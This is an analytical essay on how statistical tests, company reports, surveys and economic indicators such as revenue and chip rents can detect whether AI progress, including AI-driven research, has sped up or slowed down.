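The basic formula gives a delay of nine or ten months for the change from 6 to 14 points a year in September 2024, so the change should have been detectable by mid-2025. Analysts established it later than that. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizons at 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. It concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster. That seems fair, because the data had only just become sufficient to show the change.

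### Simulated accelerations and false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested detection on simulated data, where they knew the true trend. In a typical simulation, 60 models were released each year, and capability improved by 0.55 units a year until the rate doubled at the start of 2027. Each model's capability had a random error of 0.05 units, or a little over one ECI point. They gave the models scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, rebuilt the capability index from those scores, and fitted a broken line without specifying where the break was. They counted a detection when the *slope ratio*, the rate after the break divided by the rate before it, exceeded a set threshold.

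In the simulations, a doubling could be detected within 2 to 3 months when all models sped up. The delay formula gives 2.3 months for the same values, so the short delay mostly reflects the assumption of 60 informative models a year and isn't evidence that real observers could be so quick. With 7.5 a year, the formula gives twice the delay.

Noise had the largest effect on detection delay in the simulations. When Ho and colleagues raised it eightfold, from half its normal level to four times normal, the delay grew 4.1-fold on average. The formula gives a fourfold increase, since 8^(2/3) is 4. The share of models that sped up had the second-largest effect. Detection was 27% faster when all of them sped up than when only a quarter did.

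According to the formula, a fourfold acceleration should be detectable in about half the time a twofold one takes, but in the simulations it was detected only slightly sooner. False alarms may partly explain this, because an alarm caused by noise arrives just as early whether the real change is large or small.

When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of runs on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the window. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate of progress has just doubled, and the test catches 90% of real doublings. With a 38% false alarm rate, an alarm raises that probability only to about 21%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

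A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more real changes. The slope ratio estimated from the historical data was 1.95, so the method would not have flagged the 2024 acceleration with a threshold of 2.

### Monitoring one release at a time

Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from the literature on *sequential tests*, which statisticians designed for data that keep arriving. An ordinary test is meant to be run only once. Someone who reruns one at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

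The best-known sequential test is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It adds up how far each new score falls from the old trend, so that many small misses in the same direction eventually count as much as a large one. A version for detecting slowdowns works like this:

1. Start a running total at 0.
2. For each new model, measure how far its score falls short of the old trend, in units of σ.
3. Subtract an allowance, usually 0.5, so that ordinary noise drains away.
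4. Add the result to the running total, and reset the total to 0 if it goes negative.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold, often 5.

Suppose growth halves from 15 to 7.5 points a year, with σ = 2 and a new model every two months. Leaving out the noise, the totals would be:

| Months after the change | Shortfall in points | Shortfall in units of σ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
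| 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 3.13 | 6.9 |

The alarm comes with the fifth model, after 10 months, about when the formula predicts. Sequential testing lets the analyst check after every release and still know the false alarm rate, though here it has not made the change easier to detect. If the errors are independent and the trend is known, running this test in both directions produces one false alarm in about 465 models, or one in nearly 80 years at this pace.

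AI data don't meet those conditions. If the analyst has overestimated the old slope by 2 points a year, the shortfall grows with every release and triggers a false alarm in under two years. Updating the baseline as data come in reduces this risk, but it also makes a slow change harder to detect, because the baseline shifts with it.

Overlapping data can also make a CUSUM result misleading. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied CUSUM to a series measuring how far a single general factor explains the differences between models on four benchmarks. The test found a change in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004. But each value in the series added just one model to those used for the previous value, so neighbouring values shared nearly all their data. The paper also cautions that the significance test mixes up a gradual trend with a sudden change. The low p-value is therefore much weaker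 evidence of a break than it looks.

### Why slowdowns are harder to see

The growth rate can triple or quadruple, but it can't fall by more than 100%. From a baseline of 15 points a year, a complete stop changes the rate by 15 points, the same amount as a doubling. A halving changes it by 7.5 points and takes about 1.6 times as long to detect as either.

Charts that show only record-setting models make a slowdown take longer to detect. A model appears on such a chart only if it beats every earlier one, so fewer points are added when progress slows. If growth halves and records come half as often, the basic delay for detecting the halving rises from 10 months to nearly 13. During an acceleration, records come more often and the evidence builds up faster. If progress stops, the chart may gain no new points, and a line fitted to the existing ones keeps the same slope.

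Noise can produce record scores even after progress has stopped. If ten models in a row have the same true ability and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points above that ability on average, and a chart of records would show this as growth.

Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. No model had beaten it when Epoch AI took its data on 1 September, by which time the fitted trend had reached about 165. The lower edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model does not pass 162.5 until 17 September. So if frontier progress had stopped on 9 June, the record would have stayed inside the interval for 100 days.

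Progress had not stopped during the gap between records. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in late May, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, scored 161.6 eight weeks later. A chart of records leaves out both models, but comparing them shows that one company's models were improving quickly in the middle of the gap. By November, newer models had taken the top two places on the index.

Epoch AI's April study partly guarded against this problem by preparing the data in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two were daily series. One carried the current record forward as a flat line, so that time without a new record counts as a lack of progress. The other drew a straight line from each record to the next, so that more frequent releases would not by themselves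 look like faster progress. The study's main conclusions held in all four versions. The numbered releases and the flat daily series are better than a chart of records for spotting a plateau. But daily values are not independent, so a hundred days without a record count as only one piece of evidence.

### S-curves before the bend

Some analysts expect growth to follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first, bends at an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. For a time horizon h, with time t, ceiling γ, growth rate δ and inflection date t₀, the curve is

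h(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−δ(t − t₀)))

Well before t₀, this is almost identical to the exponential γ · e^(δ(t − t₀)). With an early doubling time of seven months, the S-curve falls short of that exponential by:

| Months before the inflection point | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| 28 | 6% |
| 21 | 11% |
| 14 | 20% |
| 7 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

A shortfall of 11% or 20% is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single horizon estimate, which for recent models has been a factor of two or more in either direction. So a good fit to either an exponential or an S-curve is not evidence about whether the trend will bend in a year or two.

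In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued for a near-term plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Kwa and colleagues had tried an S-curve on METR's earlier data and got an inflection point far in the future.

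Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of scale. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself. When errors are measured in minutes and squared, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon adds 144 to the total, but predicting 10 minutes for a 5-minute horizon adds only 25. The fit therefore depends mostly on a handful of recent models, and the earlier years of exponential growth have little effect on it. The S-curve's squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the two methods minimise different errors. The comparison also measures how well the curves match the data used to fit them.

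Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model's abilities and one for reasoning. The base curve bends in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined forecast is close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough.

Ge and colleagues prove that a series of overlapping S-curves, multiplied together, can look like exponential growth until the last one bends. In their simplified version, where all the curves are equally steep, the growth rate drops each time a curve bends, which would give some warning that the growth is ending. But growth in METR's time horizons sped up around the time the model's base curve was supposed to be bending.

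Later results contradict both forecasts. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after June 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the single S-curve's ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four days before the preprint, was 12 hours. That estimate alone was not decisive, because it was very uncertain and METR had changed its task suite since measuring GPT-5. But in November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours.

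The two-part model allowed more growth. METR's long-run trend, starting from about 50 minutes in early 2025, reaches 4 to 5 hours in July 2026. With reasoning then at its inflection point, horizons could roughly double again, to perhaps 10 hours. The change of tasks in November would have to explain a nearly threefold gap. Horizons on the new tasks also doubled every 3.6 months, with no sign of levelling off.

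Ge and colleagues had presented their forecast as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and asked for this kind of check against later data. Their conference version, *Position*, dropped the question mark from the title and stated that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially". Defenders could still say that a new breakthrough arrived in time. That defense would keep the model but abandon its forecast, because the model doesn't predict when breakthroughs come.

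*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* concedes that no process can grow forever, and gives the total number of cases in an epidemic as an example of a curve that flattens. But the general argument that growth must end doesn't include a date, so it is compatible with any data so far. That makes it harder to refute than a dated prediction, but less useful.

Five months of data are too few to rule out a milder version of the forecast, in which growth slowed in July 2026 but did not stop. By the delay formula, if the growth rate halved in July, the change would probably not show until between early and mid-2027.

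## Finding the cause of a change

A test for a change in trend can show that progress has sped up, but not why. Most of the likely causes are temporary. One exceptionally large training run, or a new training method that every laboratory adopts, can raise the pace for a year or two without any feedback loop.

### Rival causes of a speed-up

An unusually large training run is the easiest cause to check, if its compute is known. Each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, so a model trained with four times the compute that the trend predicts should score about 9 points above the trend line. If the extra compute accounts for the whole excess, later models should improve at the old rate.

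Without compute figures, the scores are open to many interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores to allow for a jump at Mythos, a family of models above Anthropic's Opus line. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but smaller than the doubling METR estimated.

Another possible cause is reinforcement learning scaled up from a low base. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, and total training compute grows fivefold a year. A developer can raise the compute for reinforcement learning 50-fold in the first year, which brings its share to 10%. Another 50-fold rise would use all the training compute, so growth at that pace has to end within two years. During that growth, the gains should be largest on tasks with checkable answers.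 The acceleration of 2024 fits this pattern fairly well, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that it roughly coincided with a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

A lab that is catching up can also look like a new acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out in November 2026 that the 2024 speed-up at the frontier was really a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models show no break in trend until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, but the frontier did not speed up twice, as it might have if coding agents had added a second boost. On this account, Anthropic's break came later because it scaled up reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

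The catch-up explanation is a serious alternative for late 2025, though outsiders can't check it without knowing how much compute Anthropic spent on reinforcement learning and when. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's account and the catch-up explanation therefore disagree more about 2026 than about the original break. A second rise in the slope at either company would count against the catch-up explanation.

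Training aimed at a benchmark should raise scores a lot on well-known tests but only a little on private tests of the same skill. A company's internal index deserves extra suspicion because the company chooses both the training data and the tests.

If research done by AI is causing a speed-up, algorithmic efficiency should rise faster than compute and reinforcement learning can explain, and AI's contribution to research should grow before the speed-up begins.

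| Cause | Sign that would single it out | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually large training run | The excess disappears after adjusting for compute | The old rate returns |
| Reinforcement learning from a low base | Gains are largest on checkable tasks and follow its share of compute | Growth slows once the share stops rising |
| Laboratory catching up | The laggard speeds up and the leader does not | The laggard settles at about the leader's pace |
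| Training aimed at the benchmark | Public scores pull away from private ones | New tests show the old rate |
| AI doing research | Efficiency speeds up after AI's contribution grows, most where AI does most | The rate keeps rising if the loop is strong enough |

These causes can overlap. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that an employee of a frontier company used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than the employee could have made alone. Any gain from those environments would belong in two rows of the table, so precise percentages for each cause depend partly on how the causes are defined.

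### Direct measures of AI's part in research

Two groups have proposed ways to observe AI's contribution inside companies. *When AI Builds AI* came out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes 14 metrics and their weaknesses. Many of the 14 concern human oversight. The measures below are the most useful from both lists for telling the regimes apart.

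| Measure | Proposed by | Expected change in a takeoff | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Both | Falls at an increasing rate | Better data, or algorithms that pay off only at larger scale |
| Compute for AI agents inside the company, compared with compute for customers | GovAI | Rises | Weak customer demand |
| Compute as a share of research spending | GovAI | Rises | Larger training runs or dearer chips |
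| Researchers' time spent directing and checking AI | GovAI | Rises | New company priorities |
| Size of the tasks that staff delegate, and how often people step in | CSET | Larger tasks, fewer interventions | Staff choosing easier tasks |
| Gap between the best internal and best public model | CSET | Widens | Releases delayed for safety or business reasons |

Only the first row measures progress itself. The other rows measure how much AI takes part in research, which can increase in any regime. The most informative combination is therefore the first row with any other. Rising AI involvement fits a takeoff only if efficiency growth is also accelerating.

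Even that combination can come too late. Chan and colleagues caution that most of their metrics record automation that has already happened. They also describe a case in which AI does almost all of the research, but one task still done by humans, such as setting the overall direction, limits progress. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

Toner and colleagues also found that participants at the workshop could explain away unwelcome data, whether they expected fast or slow progress. When a model fails at a task, those who expect slow progress see a basic limit, while those who expect fast progress see poor software tools that someone will soon fix. This is a good reason to agree in advance on what each measurement would mean.

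### Why staff surveys mislead

The easiest way to measure *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools raise their users' output, is to ask them. An experiment at METR showed that their answers can be very wrong.

In early 2025, Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of the time.

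The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but AI raised it by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. A job that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, while their estimates implied 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

The slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026, because the tools are now much better and these developers knew their code so well that AI could help them less. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is more relevant. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their reported fourfold uplift would be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, though, and theirs could be larger or smaller.

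METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new data among efforts to better assess AI research acceleration. Developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures.

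The problem was selection, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. It decided to redesign the experiment because randomisation stops working once people refuse to be assigned to work without AI.

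Company surveys have other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Chan and colleagues add that staff may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it, which would make the reported uplift too low.

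People also remember AI's successes on tasks that suit it. A machine-learning researcher at the CSET workshop said that models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours, but the researcher was describing well-chosen tasks. AI also makes some work so easy that people do it for the first time. An engineer who produces four times as many charts has a fourfold uplift in charts, even if three quarters of them have little value.

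### From faster people to faster progress

Converting even an accurate uplift figure into a speed-up in AI progress takes several steps. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as fast at coding, and coding used to take half their time. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the time it did, so the researchers are 1.6 times as fast overall.

If compute for experiments stays on its old path and labour has a weight of w in research, an uplift of u multiplies research effort by u^w. Better algorithms, in turn, account for only part of AI progress. In the earlier example where compute grows 4-fold and efficiency 3-fold a year, efficiency contributes ln 3 / ln 12, or about 44%, of the growth. Putting this together, and assuming no duplicated work:

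speed-up in overall progress = 0.56 + 0.44 × u^w

| Uplift across all research work | Labour weight of one third | Labour weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.08× | 1.16× |
| 4× | 1.26× | 1.67× |
| Uplift needed to double progress | about 35× | about 6× |

So a fourfold uplift in coding, with no help on anything else, would speed up overall progress by only 8% to 16%.

The bottom row covers much the same range as the estimates in a real dispute. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate, at least if uplift means that everyone works that many times faster. Its own guess is that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough, and it interprets the AI Futures Project's forecasting model as implying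 about eightfold.

In the formula above, Anthropic's figure corresponds to a labour weight of about 0.32, Redwood Research's to 0.73 and the AI Futures Project's to 0.57. They may not have calculated their figures this way, but the comparison suggests that they disagree mostly about how well labour can substitute for compute, the same unresolved question that divides forecasts of a software explosion. If everyone accepted a fourfold uplift, Anthropic's weight would imply that progress is about 1.25 times as fast as without AI, and Redwood Research's that it is 1.8 times as fast.

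The two sides may also mean different things by uplift. A fourfold increase in output that includes a lot of low-value work is worth much less than having researchers do everything four times as fast. Redwood Research thinks measuring uplift better is hard but feasible. Better measurements would help, but they would not settle the dispute without better evidence on the labour weight.

### What the companies reported in 2026

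Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though these systems can't yet design and develop their own successors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published figures, but each of the three companies measured something different.

| Producer | What it measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
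| OpenAI | Research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents completed without help | 23% in March, 46% in October | Task lengths are estimates, and the mix of tasks can change |
| OpenAI | The same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October | As above |
| OpenAI | Success by type of task in October | 79% for monitoring training runs, 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models | Types may differ in difficulty as well as in how well they suit AI |
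| Google DeepMind | Growth of its internal capability index | No significant speed-up | The index can't show how much AI contributed |
| P-Zero Research | Compute that models need to match an expert's experiments (TasteVal) | Doubling time of 14 months before December 2025, 3 months since | Eight small tasks with clear scores |

Anthropic published its estimate in September 2026. The size of the rise, from under 1% to 26%, depends on where the raters draw the line between leading a piece of work and assisting with it. If many projects were just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it.

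*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, reports that AI agents worked fewer hours than the research staff until June. By mid-August they were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. This is heavy use, but the figures don't show how much useful research it produced.

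Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person also reached its highest level since records began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had grown a lot over the same period, so extra chips may explain some of the rise. People also remained heavily involved. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once, and high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

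OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a sequel published in November, covered the agents' uneven performance. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was growing far more slowly than benchmark trends, although success on long tasks had about doubled. The March and October success rates by task length in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) help resolve this apparent contradiction.

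A logistic curve through the two lengths for each month, using the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon would have doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely moved because the curve became flatter, with success rising much more on long tasks than on short ones. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam's finding reflects unreliability on some kinds of work more than slow growth in ability.

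Google DeepMind's report is the clearest counterexample to a general speed-up. In October the news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment, which would make it an example of the first rival cause.

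Koray Kavukcuoglu's later statement that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's gains does not necessarily contradict this, since AI may only have offset ideas getting harder to find. Something may also have changed between October and late November, but an interview remark without numbers is weak evidence of that.

### What TasteVal adds

Companies have an interest in how these figures look, so an outside measurement is especially valuable. TasteVal, from the independent research group P-Zero Research, separates experiment design from coding. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip.

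At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions. The best expert attempt at each task was the baseline for the *compute multiplier*, which is the expert's compute divided by the model's. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The trend broke at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, which helps narrow down the cause. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a multiplier of just 0.14 on the four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn compared it in detail, so it needed about seven times as much computing as an expert. It is therefore unlikely to have sped up Anthropic's research in late 2025 by designing better experiments, though it could have helped by writing code, which TasteVal doesn't measure. By the autumn of 2026, help with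 experimental design had become a realistic cause of faster research.

Two side experiments give some evidence on whether the result applies to real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the multiplier fell to 40% of its usual value for Opus 4.5 and 49% for the newer Opus 5.0. Both models lost a similar proportion, so there was no sign that the growth rate depends on having a clear score. However, two models and four tasks are too few to show much.

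A model also classified 540 submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature. Most of the submissions from runs with multipliers of at least 0.5 combined known methods. This could mean that progress will slow once such combinations run out. However, the experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the tasks may not reward invention.

TasteVal shows that models are acquiring a skill that a feedback loop needs. It can't show how much laboratories use that skill, or whether it works equally well on experiments that need thousands of chips.

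### Separating a feedback loop from a one-off gain

A single rise in uplift speeds up progress temporarily. Suppose that, in the research equation, returns are 1, researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and efficiency normally triples each year. AI then raises research effort once by 59%, the effect of a fourfold uplift with a labour weight of one third. If effort otherwise keeps growing as before, efficiency at first grows 1.59 times as fast as normal. This falls to 1.23 times after about eight months and 1.10 times after 15 months, because the faster progress has used up the easier ideas sooner. If difficulty grows half as much with each improvement, and enough work is duplicated to keep returns at 1, the speed-up takes twice as long to fade.

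A speed-up that lasts two or three years therefore needs uplift that keeps rising, unless compute or human research effort has also sped up. The rise must also be large enough. Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires research output to grow by about 15% for each extra ECI point, but they estimated that it grows by about 9%.

Jaffe and Sherburn show how better experiments could close that gap. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 before, so each point now makes experiments about 15% more productive. If AI ran all the research, this would sustain the loop across most of the range of returns to better AI researchers that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would sustain the loop only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in the range once experiments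 took more than about 30% of spending. These results assume that a trend measured on single chips carries over to frontier research, which nobody has tested.

Progress on the hardest research tasks is another check. Toner and colleagues describe two ways automation could continue without a takeoff. AI might remain unable to do parts of the work, which would limit the overall pace, or each round of automation might reveal new work that only people can do. In either case, AI would improve quickly on most tasks while researchers spent more of their time on the rest. At OpenAI, the success rate for monitoring training runs would approach 100%, while the success rate for writing serving code, or the share of planning that agents do, would hardly change. In a takeoff, AI would have to improve in its weakest areas too.

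The most direct test would be for a laboratory to give a new model to a random half of its research teams for two months while the other half kept the previous one. Every team would have the same compute, and the laboratory would count only improvements that hold up in a larger training run. This would avoid the main problem with METR's follow-up, because nobody would have to work without AI. Teams share code and results, so the experiment would probably understate the new model's effect, but it would still be much better evidence than a survey.

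Accidental interruptions are poor substitutes for deliberate ones. In August 2026, security restrictions cut the computing that OpenAI allocated to experiments on its Astra models by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing went to work on other models, so comparing research output before and after would be a poor measure of Astra's value.

A laboratory would need to repeat the experiment with each model generation. Suppose two generations are ten ECI points apart. If the loop needs a 15% gain per point to sustain itself, teams with the newer model would have to produce about four times as many validated improvements as teams with the older one. A gain of 9% per point would give a ratio of about 2.4, a large gain for the laboratory but too little for a takeoff.

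## Combining signs that arrive at different times

A laboratory that ran such an experiment could learn within months whether AI was speeding up its research. Everyone else has to wait for the effects to appear in public releases, benchmarks or company accounts. Some of these signs arrive years after others, so an observer never has all the evidence at once.

### The order of arrival

Spending on data centres comes before the training they run. A developer's staff usually get the finished model before customers and outside evaluators do. Sales, AI chip rental prices and national statistics change later still. The table gives a rough lag for each step.

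| Step | Lag | Dated example | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment to working data centre | 1–2 years | The next record-size site on Epoch AI's June 2026 list is due in October 2027 | Measured from satellite images for finished sites |
| Working data centre to finished training run | 3–6 months | Anthropic moved its next run from November 2026 to January 2027, so three months of training would end around April | Guessed |
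| Finished run to internal use | Days to weeks | Most Anthropic staff could use an early Mythos Preview by late February 2026, but the end of its training has no public date | Guessed |
| Internal use to public release | 6–15 weeks | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released the comparable Claude Fable 5 on 9 June | Measured at one company |
| Public release to outside evaluation | 1–5 months | METR's chart gained an early Mythos Preview in May and no newer model until November | Measured |
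| Public release to revenue | 1–4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026 | Revenue measured, link to the model guessed |
| Public release to chip rents | Several months | Rents for H100 chips rose about 30% in the four months to spring 2026 | Rents measured, link guessed |
| Wide use to official productivity | Years, plus 5–6 weeks for publication | The first US estimate for April–June 2025 came out that August | Publication measured, the rest guessed |

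The internal dates come from a METR chart, which Brinton used in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day. From late February to late September 2026, the best internal model was about 5 AECI points ahead on average. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's earlier pace at about 16 points a year. A 5-point lead is nearly four months of progress at that pace, or just under two months at twice that pace.

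The first signs of the three regimes appear at different points in this sequence. A chip shortage shows up near the start, when nobody has begun building the data centres, so a compute bottleneck can give a year or more of notice. A plateau first appears when a finished training run gives disappointing results, which only the developer knows at the time. A software-driven takeoff begins with the models that staff use internally, and construction data give no warning of it.

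Investment is the earliest sign, but it is weak evidence. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists geometric growth in data-centre spending as a public sign of fast progress, partly because it shows how confident the big companies are. But companies order chips based on forecasts, so spending could keep rising for a year or two after a plateau had begun. The same essay calls AI's effect on AI research the most important question, but says that probably no one outside the laboratories could see it. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company.

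If better research methods doubled the pace of progress at one laboratory in January, outsiders would need roughly a year to a year and a half to detect the change. The methods would take about three months to reach a trained model, which would then take 6–15 weeks to reach the public and another 1–5 months to get an outside score. The first score would therefore arrive 5 to 12 months after the change, and a trend test would need about six more months of new models. Developers can shorten this delay by improving a model after its main training, which takes less time.

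Insiders can report a change before an independent assessment is available. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. METR's independent assessment of Anthropic followed in November. But Amodei is the chief executive of an AI company and was arguing for slowing down, so he was not a neutral witness. A statement like his is a good reason to ask for data but can't replace them.

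### Revenue and rental prices

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers who pay more for AI are probably getting more out of it. Todd found that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was on course for 8-fold growth.

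That looks like an acceleration, but total revenue can speed up without any company growing faster than before. Todd puts OpenAI's usual growth at 3–4-fold a year and Anthropic's at 10-fold. Here is an invented example with two companies that grow at constant rates:

| Year | Company growing 3.5-fold | Company growing 10-fold | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | |
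| 1 | 350 | 100 | 450 | 4.1× |
| 2 | 1,225 | 1,000 | 2,225 | 4.9× |
| 3 | 4,288 | 10,000 | 14,288 | 6.4× |

The total growth rate rises every year because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. If that company has been winning customers from the slower one, its growth should slow once it has caught up. If it keeps growing 10-fold after few customers are left to win, total AI revenue really has accelerated. Todd therefore suggested watching Anthropic's growth after it overtook OpenAI.

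Supply also limits revenue. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, a pace that would multiply it 81-fold in a year. Todd doubted that this pace could last, since there was not enough compute to serve so many customers. A later slowdown in Anthropic's growth would then be a sign of scarce chips and little evidence of whether its models were still improving.

Falling prices can also hide growth in use. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that customers paid for 79% more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in November than in October. The average price fell by 39%, so spending rose by only 8%, compared with 40% the month before. Anyone tracking only spending would see a sharp slowdown and miss the large rise in use. Use is an imperfect measure too, because lower prices encourage people to use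 AI for less valuable work.

Chip rents should rise if AI gets better faster than chip makers can add chips, because each chip can then do more valuable work. Todd estimates that one H100, which rented for around $2 an hour in spring 2026, can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker, the rent might approach a typical white-collar wage of about $50 an hour.

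Chip rents had been falling by about 30% a year as newer chips became more efficient. At that rate they would have dropped 11% in four months, but they rose 30%, leaving them nearly 50% above the old trend. Todd wondered whether the rise was temporary and caused by the popularity of Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork.

A takeoff and a compute bottleneck both push rents up, the first by raising demand and the second by restricting supply. Chip sales help to tell them apart. If rents rise while the supply of computing power grows at its usual pace, demand must have grown. Even then, customers may only be finding more uses for existing models, which can happen on the baseline trend or early in a plateau.

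The price is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures for mid-October. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. The second is 29% higher, so an analyst who switched from transactions to advertised prices could create an apparent rise as large as the one Todd found. Rents are useful only if the same measure covers the whole period.

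### Why national productivity can look ordinary

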